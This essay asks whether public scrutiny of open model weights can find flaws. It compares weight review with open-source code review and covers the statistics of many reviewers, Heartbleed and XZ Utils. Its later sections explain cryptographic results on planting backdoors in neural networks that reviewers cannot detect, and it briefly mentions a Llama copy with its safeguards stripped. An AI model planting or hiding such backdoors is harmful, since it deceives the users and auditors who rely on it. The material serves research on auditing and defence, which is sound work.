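# Whether Open Scrutiny Can Find Flaws in Neural Network Weights

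## What outsiders can inspect when a model's weights are public

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers, called weights. The language models behind chatbots have billions of weights. Developers choose a training procedure that adjusts the weights over many examples, rather than setting each one themselves. After training, the weights determine how the network responds to new inputs. Some companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others, such as Meta and the Chinese firms Alibaba and Moonshot, publish the weights as files that anyone may download and run. A model released this way has *open weights*.

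Supporters of publishing model weights often argue that it improves safety, because many people can examine a model that anyone can download, and its flaws will be found sooner than they would inside one company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an open letter of July 2024 that open-source AI should be "significantly safer since the systems are more transparent and can be widely scrutinized" (quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*). He borrowed the argument from open-source software, where programmers publish their code and where Eric Raymond argued that, with enough readers, somebody will spot any given bug. But reading weights is different from reading a program, so how far the argument applies to weights depends on what people can learn from the files they download.

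### What a weight is

Take a lamp on a staircase, with one switch at the top of the stairs and one at the bottom. The lamp should be on when exactly one switch is up. A programmer can write that in a line: the lamp is on if *a* differs from *b*, where *a* and *b* stand for the two switches and take the value 1 for up and 0 for down. A very small network can do the same job in three steps:

- *h*₁ = max(0, 1·*a* + 1·*b* + 0)
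- *h*₂ = max(0, 1·*a* + 1·*b* − 1)
- lamp = 1·*h*₁ − 2·*h*₂

The weights here are the eight fixed numbers that multiply or shift other values (1, 1, 0, then 1, 1, −1, then 1, −2). With both switches down, *h*₁, *h*₂ and the lamp are all 0. With one switch up, *h*₁ is 1, *h*₂ is 0, and the lamp is 1. With both up, *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 1, so the lamp is 2 − 2 = 0, as it should be. The network's *activations* are *h*₁ and *h*₂, the intermediate values it computes, which change with the input.

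Suppose the last weight were −1 instead of −2. With both switches up, the sum would be 2 − 1 = 1, and the lamp would turn on when it should stay off. The other three cases would still come out right because *h*₂ is 0 in each, so a tester who never tried both switches together would miss the error. In the written program, the equivalent mistake would be the line "on if either switch is up", and a reader who knows how stair lamps should work could spot it without running the program.

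A reader of the weights can't do that with the −1. If the three weights that feed *h*₂ are doubled to 2, 2 and −2, *h*₂ comes out twice as large and a final weight of −1 is correct. Whether the −1 is a fault therefore depends on the rest of the network. A reviewer can compare a line of code with what its author was trying to do, but no one intended this weight to be −1 or −2, because training stops at whatever combination works. OpenAI's researchers made much the same observation in presenting *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, noting that people do not write these models as explicit step-by-step instructions. In response, they trained networks in which most weights are zero, so that the working parts are few enough to follow. Such networks are extremely expensive to train and run, and the researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would build a leading model this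 way.

An outsider can check a network with eight weights and four possible inputs by trying all four, but nobody can try every input to a language model, because the possible inputs are all the texts anyone might type.

AI models may turn out to be better than people at interpreting weights. In November 2026 four researchers, led by Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had inferred from a small network's weights alone that it played the video game Pong. The programmer Simon Willison then got a similar result from an open model small enough to run on his own computer, which he described in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026). The networks studied were tiny compared with the models interpreting them. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one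 another’s brains*, suspected that Astra could do this only because its training had included earlier experiments by people, and he thought a full understanding of leading models was still a long way off.

### What a reviewer can do with the files

A reviewer is any person, team or program that examines a model for flaws. With a closed model, reviewers have *black-box access*, which means they can send inputs and see outputs, at the price and under the rules the company sets. Open weights give them *white-box access*, which means they can also read and change the weights and activations.

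The simplest thing outsiders can do with public weights is run the model as often as they like. No company can close a reviewer's account, and the file stays the same, so a second reviewer can repeat a test on the same model a year later. The only limit is the cost of hardware, which is substantial for the largest models.

By reading activations, a reviewer can compare a network's internal behavior when it is right and when it is wrong. David Zax, writing for IBM, describes a tool called vLLM-Hook that works along these lines. In his example, a bank's model usually names the right product but one time in a hundred names a rival bank's similar product. The engineer must first have seen the error and load examples of it into the tool, which then picks out the connections that seem to cause it and can apply a correction as the model runs.

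Reviewers can test a suspicion about what part of a network does by editing it. In the lamp network, forcing *h*₂ to 0 causes an error only when both switches are up, which is good evidence that *h*₂ is there to handle that case. Reviewers can also retrain the model on new examples to see how readily it changes, for instance whether a behaviour that the developer trained away comes back. People with no interest in review can edit and retrain the model too. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, point to "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model from which outsiders had stripped all the safeguards.

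Finally, many released models are further-trained versions of an earlier one, the *base model*, and where both are public, a reviewer can subtract the base model's weights from the released model's, number by number, to get the *weight difference*. If someone took the correct lamp network and published an altered copy with −1 at the end, the weight difference would be zero in seven places and 1 in the eighth, and a reviewer would know at once where to look. Real cases are harder because further training commonly changes a great many weights by small amounts. Subtraction also can't reveal a fault that was already in the base model, since a fault present in both copies cancels to zero.

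### What stays hidden

Weights are the end product of training, and most developers who publish them keep their other training materials private. According to the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, an open-weight release usually lacks the training code, the training data, a full account of what the data contained, and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The Initiative considers a model open source only if its developer also releases the training code and either the data or a detailed description of it.

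In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the Open Source Initiative acknowledges that weights give some insight into why a model produced an output, but argues that nobody can fully inspect the model without the code and the data. Its example is Olmo, a fully released language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and tracked how the model memorised or forgot it. They could not have done this with the finished weights alone, because training would already have ended.

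The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, compares an open-weight release to a cake that comes without its recipe. One can add icing but can't change what went into it. He points out, for example, that a regulator can't look up what the training data contained about biological weapons, and that a scientist can't check whether a test's questions were in the training data, in which case a high score might be recall. Outsiders can still experiment on open-weight models by reading activations and editing weights, so Marcus goes too far when he says that these models cannot serve for "proper science". But outsiders can't experiment on how the model came to be the way it is.

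Reviewers with access to a model's weights can inspect the effects of its training choices, but they have to guess at the choices themselves unless the developer documents them. This casts doubt on the common claim that open weights make training choices inspectable. Thinking Machines Lab, which releases open-weight models, made this claim in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

### Four kinds of flaw and what counts as finding one

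People who argue over whether open scrutiny "finds flaws" often mean different flaws and different kinds of finding. A reviewer may notice that a model behaves oddly without locating the cause, and showing that some flaw is absent is a different task again. The MIT work illustrates the difference between noticing a flaw and locating its cause. Takehi and his colleagues also gave Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba language model with about 800 million weights. The model was already known to be faulty because it kept repeating fragments of its own reasoning. According to iXBT's Russian report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), 93% of its answers on a set of mathematics problems ran on until they hit the length limit. Astra studied the model's answers to practice problems, traced the looping to a pattern in two layers, the 15th and the 19th, and changed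 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the total, without retraining. The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%, and the model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The looping was easy to notice, but locating its cause was impressive. A third of the answers still ran to the limit after the repair, however, and the result does not rule out a second cause. The same approach produced no meaningful improvement in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that hardly looped at all. Its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from any one place, so some failures may have no location for a reviewer to find.

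A *flaw*, then, can be any of four things, and they differ a good deal in how hard these steps are.

The files released with a model include software that loads and runs it. This software can contain mistakes, or code planted to attack the user's computer. The open-source argument for public scrutiny applies to it almost unchanged. Because a person wrote the software, a reviewer can compare it with its purpose, point to a faulty line, and, if the file is small enough, make a fair case that nothing else is wrong.

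In **an unplanned failure**, the model does badly at something its developers wanted it to do well, as with Qwen's loops or the bank's misnamed product. An input that reliably triggers the failure is enough to detect it. To locate it, a reviewer needs to find a part of the network that can be changed to remove the failure while leaving other behaviour mostly unchanged. Reviewers can show that a failure is absent only for the inputs someone has tried.

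A **learned bias** is a systematic tendency that the model picked up in training. No single output reveals it, so a reviewer has to compare many outputs against some standard. Nobel and colleagues give the mild example of language models' frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text. Anyone can count how often the word appears, but outsiders can only make an educated guess at where this pattern came from. The cause of this kind of flaw may lie in the data and not be recoverable from the weights. To show that a model lacks a bias, a reviewer must first specify the bias and how to measure it, and reviewers may disagree about whether a given tendency is a fault.

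A **planted backdoor** is behavior that someone has deliberately trained into a model to appear only when a *trigger* is present, such as a phrase, a date or a subtler feature of the input. In a February 2026 post, Microsoft distinguishes this from malicious code in model files, which scanners can look for. A backdoored model runs no hostile code; it has learned a conditional rule and behaves normally without the trigger. A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger must either stumble on it or reconstruct it by examining the model's internals. Users want to know whether a model is free of backdoors, but mathematicians have described some that no practical test could reveal.

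Reviewers can also raise a *false alarm*, which means reporting a flaw that doesn't exist or misidentifying one that does. Flagging the final −1 in the rescaled lamp network would have been a false alarm.

### The public argument

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July aimed at American policymakers, gave the safety claim its broadest backing. Fortune (2026) counted roughly 25 signatories at first. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), though both sell mostly closed models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number of signatories at 235 by 2 August.

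Most of the letter concerns economics: cheaper access, more competition, and customers who are not tied to one supplier. But it also appeals to scrutiny. The signatories wrote that open weights let a broad community of researchers and developers "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time", and that open-source software had shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. Their wording is more careful than Zuckerberg's. They wrote of examining *behaviour*, which much black-box testing can also do, and said that AI safety "may" depend on letting more people test the models. They offered no case in which outsiders had found a flaw by looking at weights. They also conceded that a developer cannot take back released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. That matters for the comparison with software, where finding a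 bug normally leads to a corrected version of the same program. Nobel and colleagues point out that people who build on an open-weight model may have to ask its developer for the repair, much as they would with a closed one.

Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days that the company had never sought a ban on open weights and agreed with much of the letter. He rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, thought the opposite at least as likely, and wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. His reasons were mostly about misuse, as was most of the debate that summer, and people can hold these views without having a view on whether inspection works. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, in Astral Codex Ten, for example, compares open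 weights to published code in one sentence and is mostly about hacking and bioterrorism. Zuckerberg's own doubts had also been about misuse. Fortune (2025) read his July 2025 manifesto as a warning that the most powerful systems might be too powerful to leave open. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Meta was again releasing open weights, with a 6,500-word essay from Zuckerberg defending them.

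Semgrep, a company that makes tools for finding security faults in code, argued in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) that open-weight models are harder to check than ordinary software from an unknown supplier. Semgrep wrote that an analyst can take apart a program supplied only as machine code and arrive at a total description of what it does, but that nobody can do anything close to that with a model. This overstates what analysts can do, since no one has a total description of any large program either. But each machine instruction has a defined meaning that an analyst can look up, so a weaker form of the comparison still holds. Semgrep added that there is no reliable way to tell whether someone has planted a backdoor in a model. It also said that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model, but this is less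 reassuring without a reliable test.

A security blogger replied in flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* that every known method of detecting backdoors needs some kind of access, whether to compare weights, reconstruct triggers, or probe activations. With closed weights, no independent auditor can start looking, and the company can replace the model overnight without telling anyone. Both sides can be right, because Semgrep claimed that having the weights is not enough to find a backdoor, while the blogger showed that it is often necessary. Anthropic's researchers built probes that read a model's activations for signs of an active backdoor, and these scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. But Anthropic had planted those backdoors itself, so the result is weak evidence of how well a reviewer would do without knowing whether there was anything to find. Semgrep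 softened its position a month later, acknowledging in *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* that having the weights lets people audit some of what a model does.

Semgrep and the blogger also disagreed over an example from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, which secretly inserted a backdoor into what it translated, including later versions of itself. The source code was clean, so reading it revealed nothing. Semgrep concluded that one has to trust everything that went into building a system. The blogger answered that software engineers can defend against this with David Wheeler's method, which is to rebuild the compiler with the help of an independent one and compare the results, and that the equivalent for a neural network is to retrain it from data of known origin. But retraining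 requires the data, as the blogger acknowledged, and an open-weight release usually comes without it. Even with the data, the check would be looser than Wheeler's, because two runs of the same training recipe tend to end in different weights, so an auditor could not simply compare the files.

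## How the number and variety of reviewers affect what is found

Eric Raymond made the case for many reviewers in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (2002), an essay about Linux that he first circulated in 1997. Linus Torvalds had started Linux, a free operating system, in 1991, and volunteers helped to write it. He released new versions constantly, at first sometimes more than one a day, and treated his users as fellow developers. Most programmers then believed that a large program should be released rarely, after a small team had spent months removing its bugs. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond argued that Torvalds's approach worked because, with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. He called this Linus's law, and his shorter version, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," became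 famous.

Raymond based the law on the variety of reviewers as well as their number. Users put a program to different uses, and co-developers examine it with different tools and habits of attention. Each new tester therefore raises the chance that someone's tools suit the deepest bug and make it shallow to that person, even though it gets no easier for the program's author. Torvalds corrected him on one point, saying that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. With neural networks, understanding and fixing a problem may often be harder than finding it, as it was with the looping Qwen model.

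Raymond's evidence for the law was weak. He argued that if it were false, a system as complex as Linux, with so many contributors, should by then have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. But Linux could also have survived because Torvalds was, by Raymond's own account, an unusually good engineer. *Do many eyes make all bugs shallow* (2009), a blog post, lists the objections that Robert Glass raised in his book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*. Glass thought it self-evident that a bug's depth has nothing to do with how many people are looking for it. He cited studies in which extra reviewers added very little after the first three or four, and he complained that the law had no empirical support. The objection about depth misses Raymond's meaning, since a bug that is deep for one person can be shallow for another. The finding about extra reviewers is more serious, but judging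 how much it proves takes some arithmetic.

### The simple formula

Suppose that each reviewer finds a given flaw with probability *p*, and that the reviewers work independently. One reviewer misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.5, one reviewer finds half of the flaws, two find 75%, three find 88% and four find 94%. A fifth adds only three percentage points. So returns fall off after three or four reviewers even if Raymond is right, because few flaws are left to find. Glass's point is evidence against the law only where returns fall off while many flaws remain.

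That can happen because the formula gives every flaw the same *p*, and some flaws are hard for everybody to find. Two NASA researchers worked out the consequences for a related problem. Engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the finished programs vote on each output. They hoped the programs would fail independently, but *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that keeping the teams apart does not guarantee this.

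They illustrated the point with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, with one condition chosen at random for both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of trials (½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6²), rather than the 25% expected if the results were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but if the first lands tails, the condition was probably the one that favours tails, so the second is more likely to land tails too.

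Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, carried the same reasoning over to the search for faults. Write θ for the probability that a reviewer misses a particular flaw, and let θ vary from flaw to flaw. Then, for a flaw picked at random,

chance that two reviewers both miss it = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The simple formula leaves out the variance, which is positive unless every flaw is equally hard to find. For reviewers who share a method, the formula therefore gives too optimistic a result in every realistic case. If the first reviewer misses a flaw, the flaw is more likely to be a hard one, so the second reviewer is more likely to miss it too.

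The gap can be large. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programs that fail, on average, on 2 inputs in 10,000, with a few inputs on which up to a tenth of the programs fail. If failures were independent, five programs voting together would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but with this uneven difficulty it took seventeen. They had to make up the spread of difficulty because nobody had measured one.

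### An experiment with 27 programs

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The students wrote 27 programs to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million.

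All 27 programs were right on more than 99% of the tests, 23 of them on more than 99.9%, and six never failed. Yet on some tests eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at such low rates, the chance of even one such test in a million would have been less than one in a billion. Knight and Leveson, as quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They had also asked the students which parts of the problem gave them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation well, but an experiment with one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers can't show how large the effect is elsewhere.

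According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment again with many versions of one program because language models have made programs so cheap to write. Reviews by language models are cheap too, but a thousand copies of one model searching for flaws would probably share more blind spots than 27 students did, because the copies all have the same training.

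### Reviewers who miss different flaws

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, changed one assumption in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They let the teams use different methods, so that what is hard for one team may be easy for another, and showed that the programs could in theory fail together less often than independent ones would. For reviewers with methods A and B, the corresponding formula is

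chance that both miss = (average θ for A) × (average θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same flaws. It is negative if B tends to find the flaws that A tends to miss, and then the pair finds more flaws than the simple formula predicts.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of a system's flaws are visible only to method A and half only to method B. If a reviewer with the right method finds a given flaw with probability 0.8, any one reviewer finds 40% of all the flaws on average, so *p* in the simple formula is 0.4.

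| Reviewers | Share of flaws found | Simple formula with *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One A | 40% | 40% |
| Two As | 48% | 64% |
| One A and one B | 80% | 64% |
| Ten As | about 50% | 99.4% |
| Five As and five Bs | 99.97% | 99.4% |

Ten A reviewers find fewer flaws than one A and one B, and a thousand As would find no more than ten As would. The returns from adding As diminish while half the flaws remain, which is the situation where Glass's objection applies.

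The As could not tell this from their own results. Suppose there are 100 flaws and two As find 40 each, with 32 in common. A standard way to estimate the total from two searches is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50. Together they have found 48, so they would conclude that about two remain, when 52 do. Agreement between reviewers is evidence that few flaws remain only if the reviewers could have found different ones.

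Real methods seldom find completely separate sets of flaws. Littlewood and colleagues mention that case only in a footnote, as having no practical relevance, and the effect in their own data is milder. The data came from an experiment in which 27 computer science students checked railway signalling programs by reading the code and 36 others tested them by running them. The experimenters had put eight faults into each of two programs, and either method could in principle reveal every fault. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers missed one fault, while 28% of the testers and 81% of the checkers missed another.

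From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how pairs of reviewers would do. In the second program, two checkers would miss 25.3% of the faults and two testers 32.9%, but one of each would miss only 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if they missed faults independently. In the first program, the two groups tended slightly to have trouble with the same faults, but the mixed pair would still miss the fewest, 19.9%, against 23.5% for two checkers and 28.2% for two testers. The researchers also proved that, in general, if two reviewers using method A would do as well as two using method B, one of each does better than either pair. But if one method is much stronger, two reviewers using it can do better than a mixed pair.

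The experiment used only sixteen planted faults, and the reviewers in each pair did not actually work together. Even so, it supports Raymond's reason better than his slogan, because adding a second reviewer helped most when that person did a different job from the first. Neural networks may come closer to the extreme case than railway software does. Reviewers with black-box access have almost no chance of finding a long secret trigger, however many of them there are, so for that kind of backdoor they are all As. Laboratory tests with planted flaws can measure whether reviewers with white-box access are Bs.

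### Bug bounties and the Linux kernel

Companies that run bug bounties pay outsiders for each security flaw they report. In a 2017 paper with Raymond's slogan in its title, Thomas Maillart and colleagues analysed 35 public bounty schemes on HackerOne. They found that any one researcher could expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in a given scheme, while schemes benefited from large crowds. This fits Raymond's reasoning, since people run out of bugs that their own skills can find and others have to find the rest. The chance of finding a bug also fell as a scheme aged, roughly in proportion to 1/*t*⁰·⁴, where *t* is the time since launch, so at ten times the age it was about 40% of what it had been. But new schemes drew researchers away from old ones, so a scheme that received few reports could still have undiscovered bugs.

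Meneely and Williams (2009) looked for evidence of the law in the Linux kernel, the core of the system Raymond had written about. Their data, described in *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely and Williams, 2008), came from the version that Red Hat distributed. Over about 15 months, 557 developers had worked on the kernel's 10,454 files, and 205 of those files, or 2%, had a vulnerability that needed a patch after release. In the 2009 paper, files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files that fewer had changed.

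This is weaker evidence against Linus's law than it appears. Meneely and Williams took it as a sign that having too many developers can harm a program, but they counted developers who had changed the files, not people who had reviewed them, and large, complicated files attract more changes. The study could also include only vulnerabilities that somebody had found. If more reviewers do find more bugs, the most closely reviewed files will have the most recorded vulnerabilities.

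### Heartbleed and XZ Utils

The *n* in the formulas is the number of people who look, and publishing code does not make anyone look at it. OpenSSL is a free library that much of the web has long used to encrypt traffic. One of its functions let a computer send a server a short message along with the message's length, and the server would send the message back. The code did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a single letter, claim it was 64,000 letters long, and receive the letter followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. This flaw, later known as Heartbleed, went out in a release in March 2012, and nobody announced it until April 2014.

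Two parties then found it within weeks of each other. Neel Mehta of Google was reading the code line by line, and engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon were working on a testing tool. The bug was shallow to both by Raymond's definition, yet it had lasted two years. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, quoted Linus's law and said that in such cases "the eyeballs weren't really looking," according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*. After Heartbleed, the foundation announced a Core Infrastructure Initiative to support the security of open-source projects that many others depend on.

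The backdoor in XZ Utils, a data compression package included in most Linux systems, is a closer parallel to a planted flaw in a model. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the package for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 this person released a version with the backdoor, which let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through the standard remote login program. Jia Tan had disguised the hostile code as test data. The script that unpacked it was in the release archive but not in the public repository, where reviewers would normally read the code.

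Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ Utils backdoor by accident. In late March he noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to the package, and published his findings before most stable Linux distributions had adopted the new version. Openness helped, because Freund could inspect the code himself. With a closed product, he might only have been able to complain to the vendor. But he started looking because of a side effect that a more careful attacker could have avoided. A backdoor in a model's weights would not ordinarily cause such a delay, because the network does the same amount of arithmetic on inputs of the same length whether or not they contain the trigger.

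### What software review relies on

Once Mehta and Freund had a lead, they could read the code. Raymond's rule does not strictly require reading code. Microsoft, then Linux's great rival, pointed out in 2006 that the rule does not mention it and could apply to any software with enough testers. But Raymond himself thought that people who do not know the source code seldom send in useful bug reports, because they tend to describe only surface symptoms. Most people who download a model's weights are in that position, since they can report what the model did but can't find the cause by reading the weights. Readability is the most obvious thing weights lack, though researchers and their tools are beginning to recover some of it.

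Reviewers also need to know what the software is supposed to do. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that deciding whether an output is a failure typically requires a specification that covers every possible input. Knight and Leveson could mark a million tests automatically because they had a trusted program to supply the right answers. Language models can be checked against known answers on some tasks, such as arithmetic, and developers publish general statements about how they want their models to behave. But most prompts have no answer key, and no one has stated what any individual weight is meant to do.

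The programmers who repaired Heartbleed added a check that discards any message whose stated length is greater than its real one. Anyone who knows the programming language can read those few lines and see that they close the hole. Software fixes can still go wrong, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that the last fix before release may make a program less reliable. But a second reviewer can check a software fix by both reading the change and rerunning the tests, whereas a change to weights can be checked only by rerunning the tests. Nobody can read the numbers that Astra changed to repair the looping Qwen model and predict how the model will respond to an untested input.

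## Mathematical limits on finding flaws in weights

Cryptographers have proved that, in certain kinds of neural network, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor and publish weights that nobody can reliably tell from those of an honestly trained network, no matter how many people inspect them. Better tools may one day let reviewers read weights about as well as programmers read code, but that would not be enough to reliably find these backdoors. The proofs cover few of the networks in everyday use, however, and some defences against backdoors do not require anyone to find them.

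### What "undetectable" means

Training starts from random numbers, so a reviewer has no single honest network to compare a file with. The reviewer can only judge whether the file looks more like the product of honest or backdoored training.

Imagine that someone tosses a coin, trains a network honestly if it lands heads and with a backdoor if it lands tails, and hands a reviewer the weights. The reviewer follows some procedure and either raises the alarm or doesn't. The *advantage* of the procedure is

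chance of an alarm if the network has the backdoor − chance of an alarm if it is honest

A procedure that flags 30% of backdoored networks and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.2, the difference between the two rates. If half the networks are backdoored, it gives the right answer 60% of the time (half of 30% plus half of 90%), compared with 50% for guessing. With that even split, the chance of a right answer is always ½ plus half the advantage.

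A backdoor is *computationally undetectable* if every efficient procedure has a negligible advantage. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. A backdoor is *statistically undetectable* if no procedure, however long it runs, can have more than a small advantage.

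### The 2022 results

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the computational definition. It gives the example of a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The network will do well when the bank tests its accuracy on past applications, but the company has planted a backdoor. For a fee, the company tells applicants how to alter a few digits of the amount they request so that the network approves the loan.

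Their result for black-box access assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography relies on the same assumption. If it holds, a trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that efficient reviewers who only send inputs and read outputs, whether alone or in a crowd, will not find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

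Open weights help against this backdoor because its mechanism was not designed to be hidden from someone reading them. A white-box reviewer might notice that the network contains a part with no legitimate purpose, but still could not work out an input that triggers the backdoor.

They also proved, for only two kinds of small network, that a reviewer with white-box access, who sees all the weights and the training data, has no efficient way to tell a tampered network from an honest one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Both kinds of network have one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves unchanged, and training adjusts only the output. The trainer runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and cheats only in drawing the random numbers.

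The proof shows that anyone with a working detector could use it to solve a well-known mathematical problem. They could train a network with a batch of numbers of unknown origin, then run the detector on the network to learn whether the numbers were random or the non-random kind that the dishonest trainer uses. Telling the two kinds apart is at least as hard as solving the well-known problem. For one of the two kinds of network, the problem is to estimate roughly how close together the nearest points are in a given lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on nobody being able to do this efficiently. For the other kind of network, the problem is to detect a hidden group of points, all linked to one another, in a large random web of links.

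No one has proved that these problems are hard. But many capable people with much to gain have tried and failed to solve the lattice problems, so a reviewer who says they have a general detector for such networks is claiming a great deal.

### Networks that the developer has scrambled

The 2022 paper left open whether white-box reviewers could also be unable to find backdoors in larger, more ordinary networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) partly answered this with a theorem that covers neural networks trained by any method, provided the developer *obfuscates* the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might obfuscate a network to protect trade secrets or private training data.

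The theorem assumes one-way functions and a powerful form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. With this scrambling, if two programs of similar size always give the same outputs, no efficient procedure can tell which of them a scrambled copy came from. Under these assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient reviewer can detect even with all the weights, because a successful detector would break either the scrambling or the one-way functions. Even a long list of original inputs paired with their altered versions does not help anyone else work out how to alter new ones, whereas a single pair is enough with the white-box backdoors of 2022. Kalavasis and colleagues extended the method to language models by also assuming that the attacker can hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

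They call their constructions purely theoretical, and current methods of obfuscation are far too slow for real networks. The theorem also compares a scrambled honest network with a scrambled backdoored one. Developers do not normally scramble the open-weight models they release, and a reviewer who met a scrambled one could reject it for that reason alone. The result is a problem for a bank that accepts scrambled software from a supplier, but much less of a problem for people who inspect ordinary open-weight models.

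### The 2026 theorem

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, did without scrambling and proved a limit on every procedure, efficient or not. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and training never changes that table. The layer also compresses, turning *n* input values into a smaller number, *m*.
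- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so that inputs to them that are far apart can't end up close together, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The backdoor lets its owner take any input and produce a different one that the network treats as almost the same. In a demonstration with small pictures of clothes, the owner altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than it placed a picture of another ankle boot. Someone could use this to get a changed picture past a system that uses the network to compare images.

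One of the theorem's two parts limits detection. It shows that no procedure that examines the weights can have an advantage greater than about √(*m*/*n*). If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold (*n*/*m* = 100), this limit is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The best reviewer would then be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Lowering the advantage to 0.01 would require a layer that compresses its input ten thousandfold.

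Detection is therefore poor, but still possible. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a quick test that comes close to the limit as networks grow. It adds up the squares of the first-layer weights, since planting the backdoor makes this sum slightly smaller on average. At *n*/*m* = 100, the test would be right a little over 51% of the time.

The other part of the theorem concerns the owner's power. Outsiders can also look for pairs of different inputs that the network treats alike. The *strength* of the backdoor is the smallest gap in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap that the owner ever has to accept. If the outsider's best gap is 1 and the owner's worst is 0.001, the strength is 1,000. It measures what the owner can do that others can't, and has nothing to do with how easy the backdoor is to notice. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least about

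2^(*n*/*m*) ÷ (√(*nm*) × β)

where β is the distortion of the later layers, the ratio between the most and the least that they stretch any distance. With *n*/*m* = 100, the top of this fraction is about 10³⁰. If *n* is 10,000 and *m* is 100, dividing by √(*nm*) still leaves about 10²⁷. The distortion can eat up even a number of that size. At a common setting, each layer's activation function can multiply β by 100, so in a network fourteen layers deep the guarantee would be gone, although the backdoor might still work.

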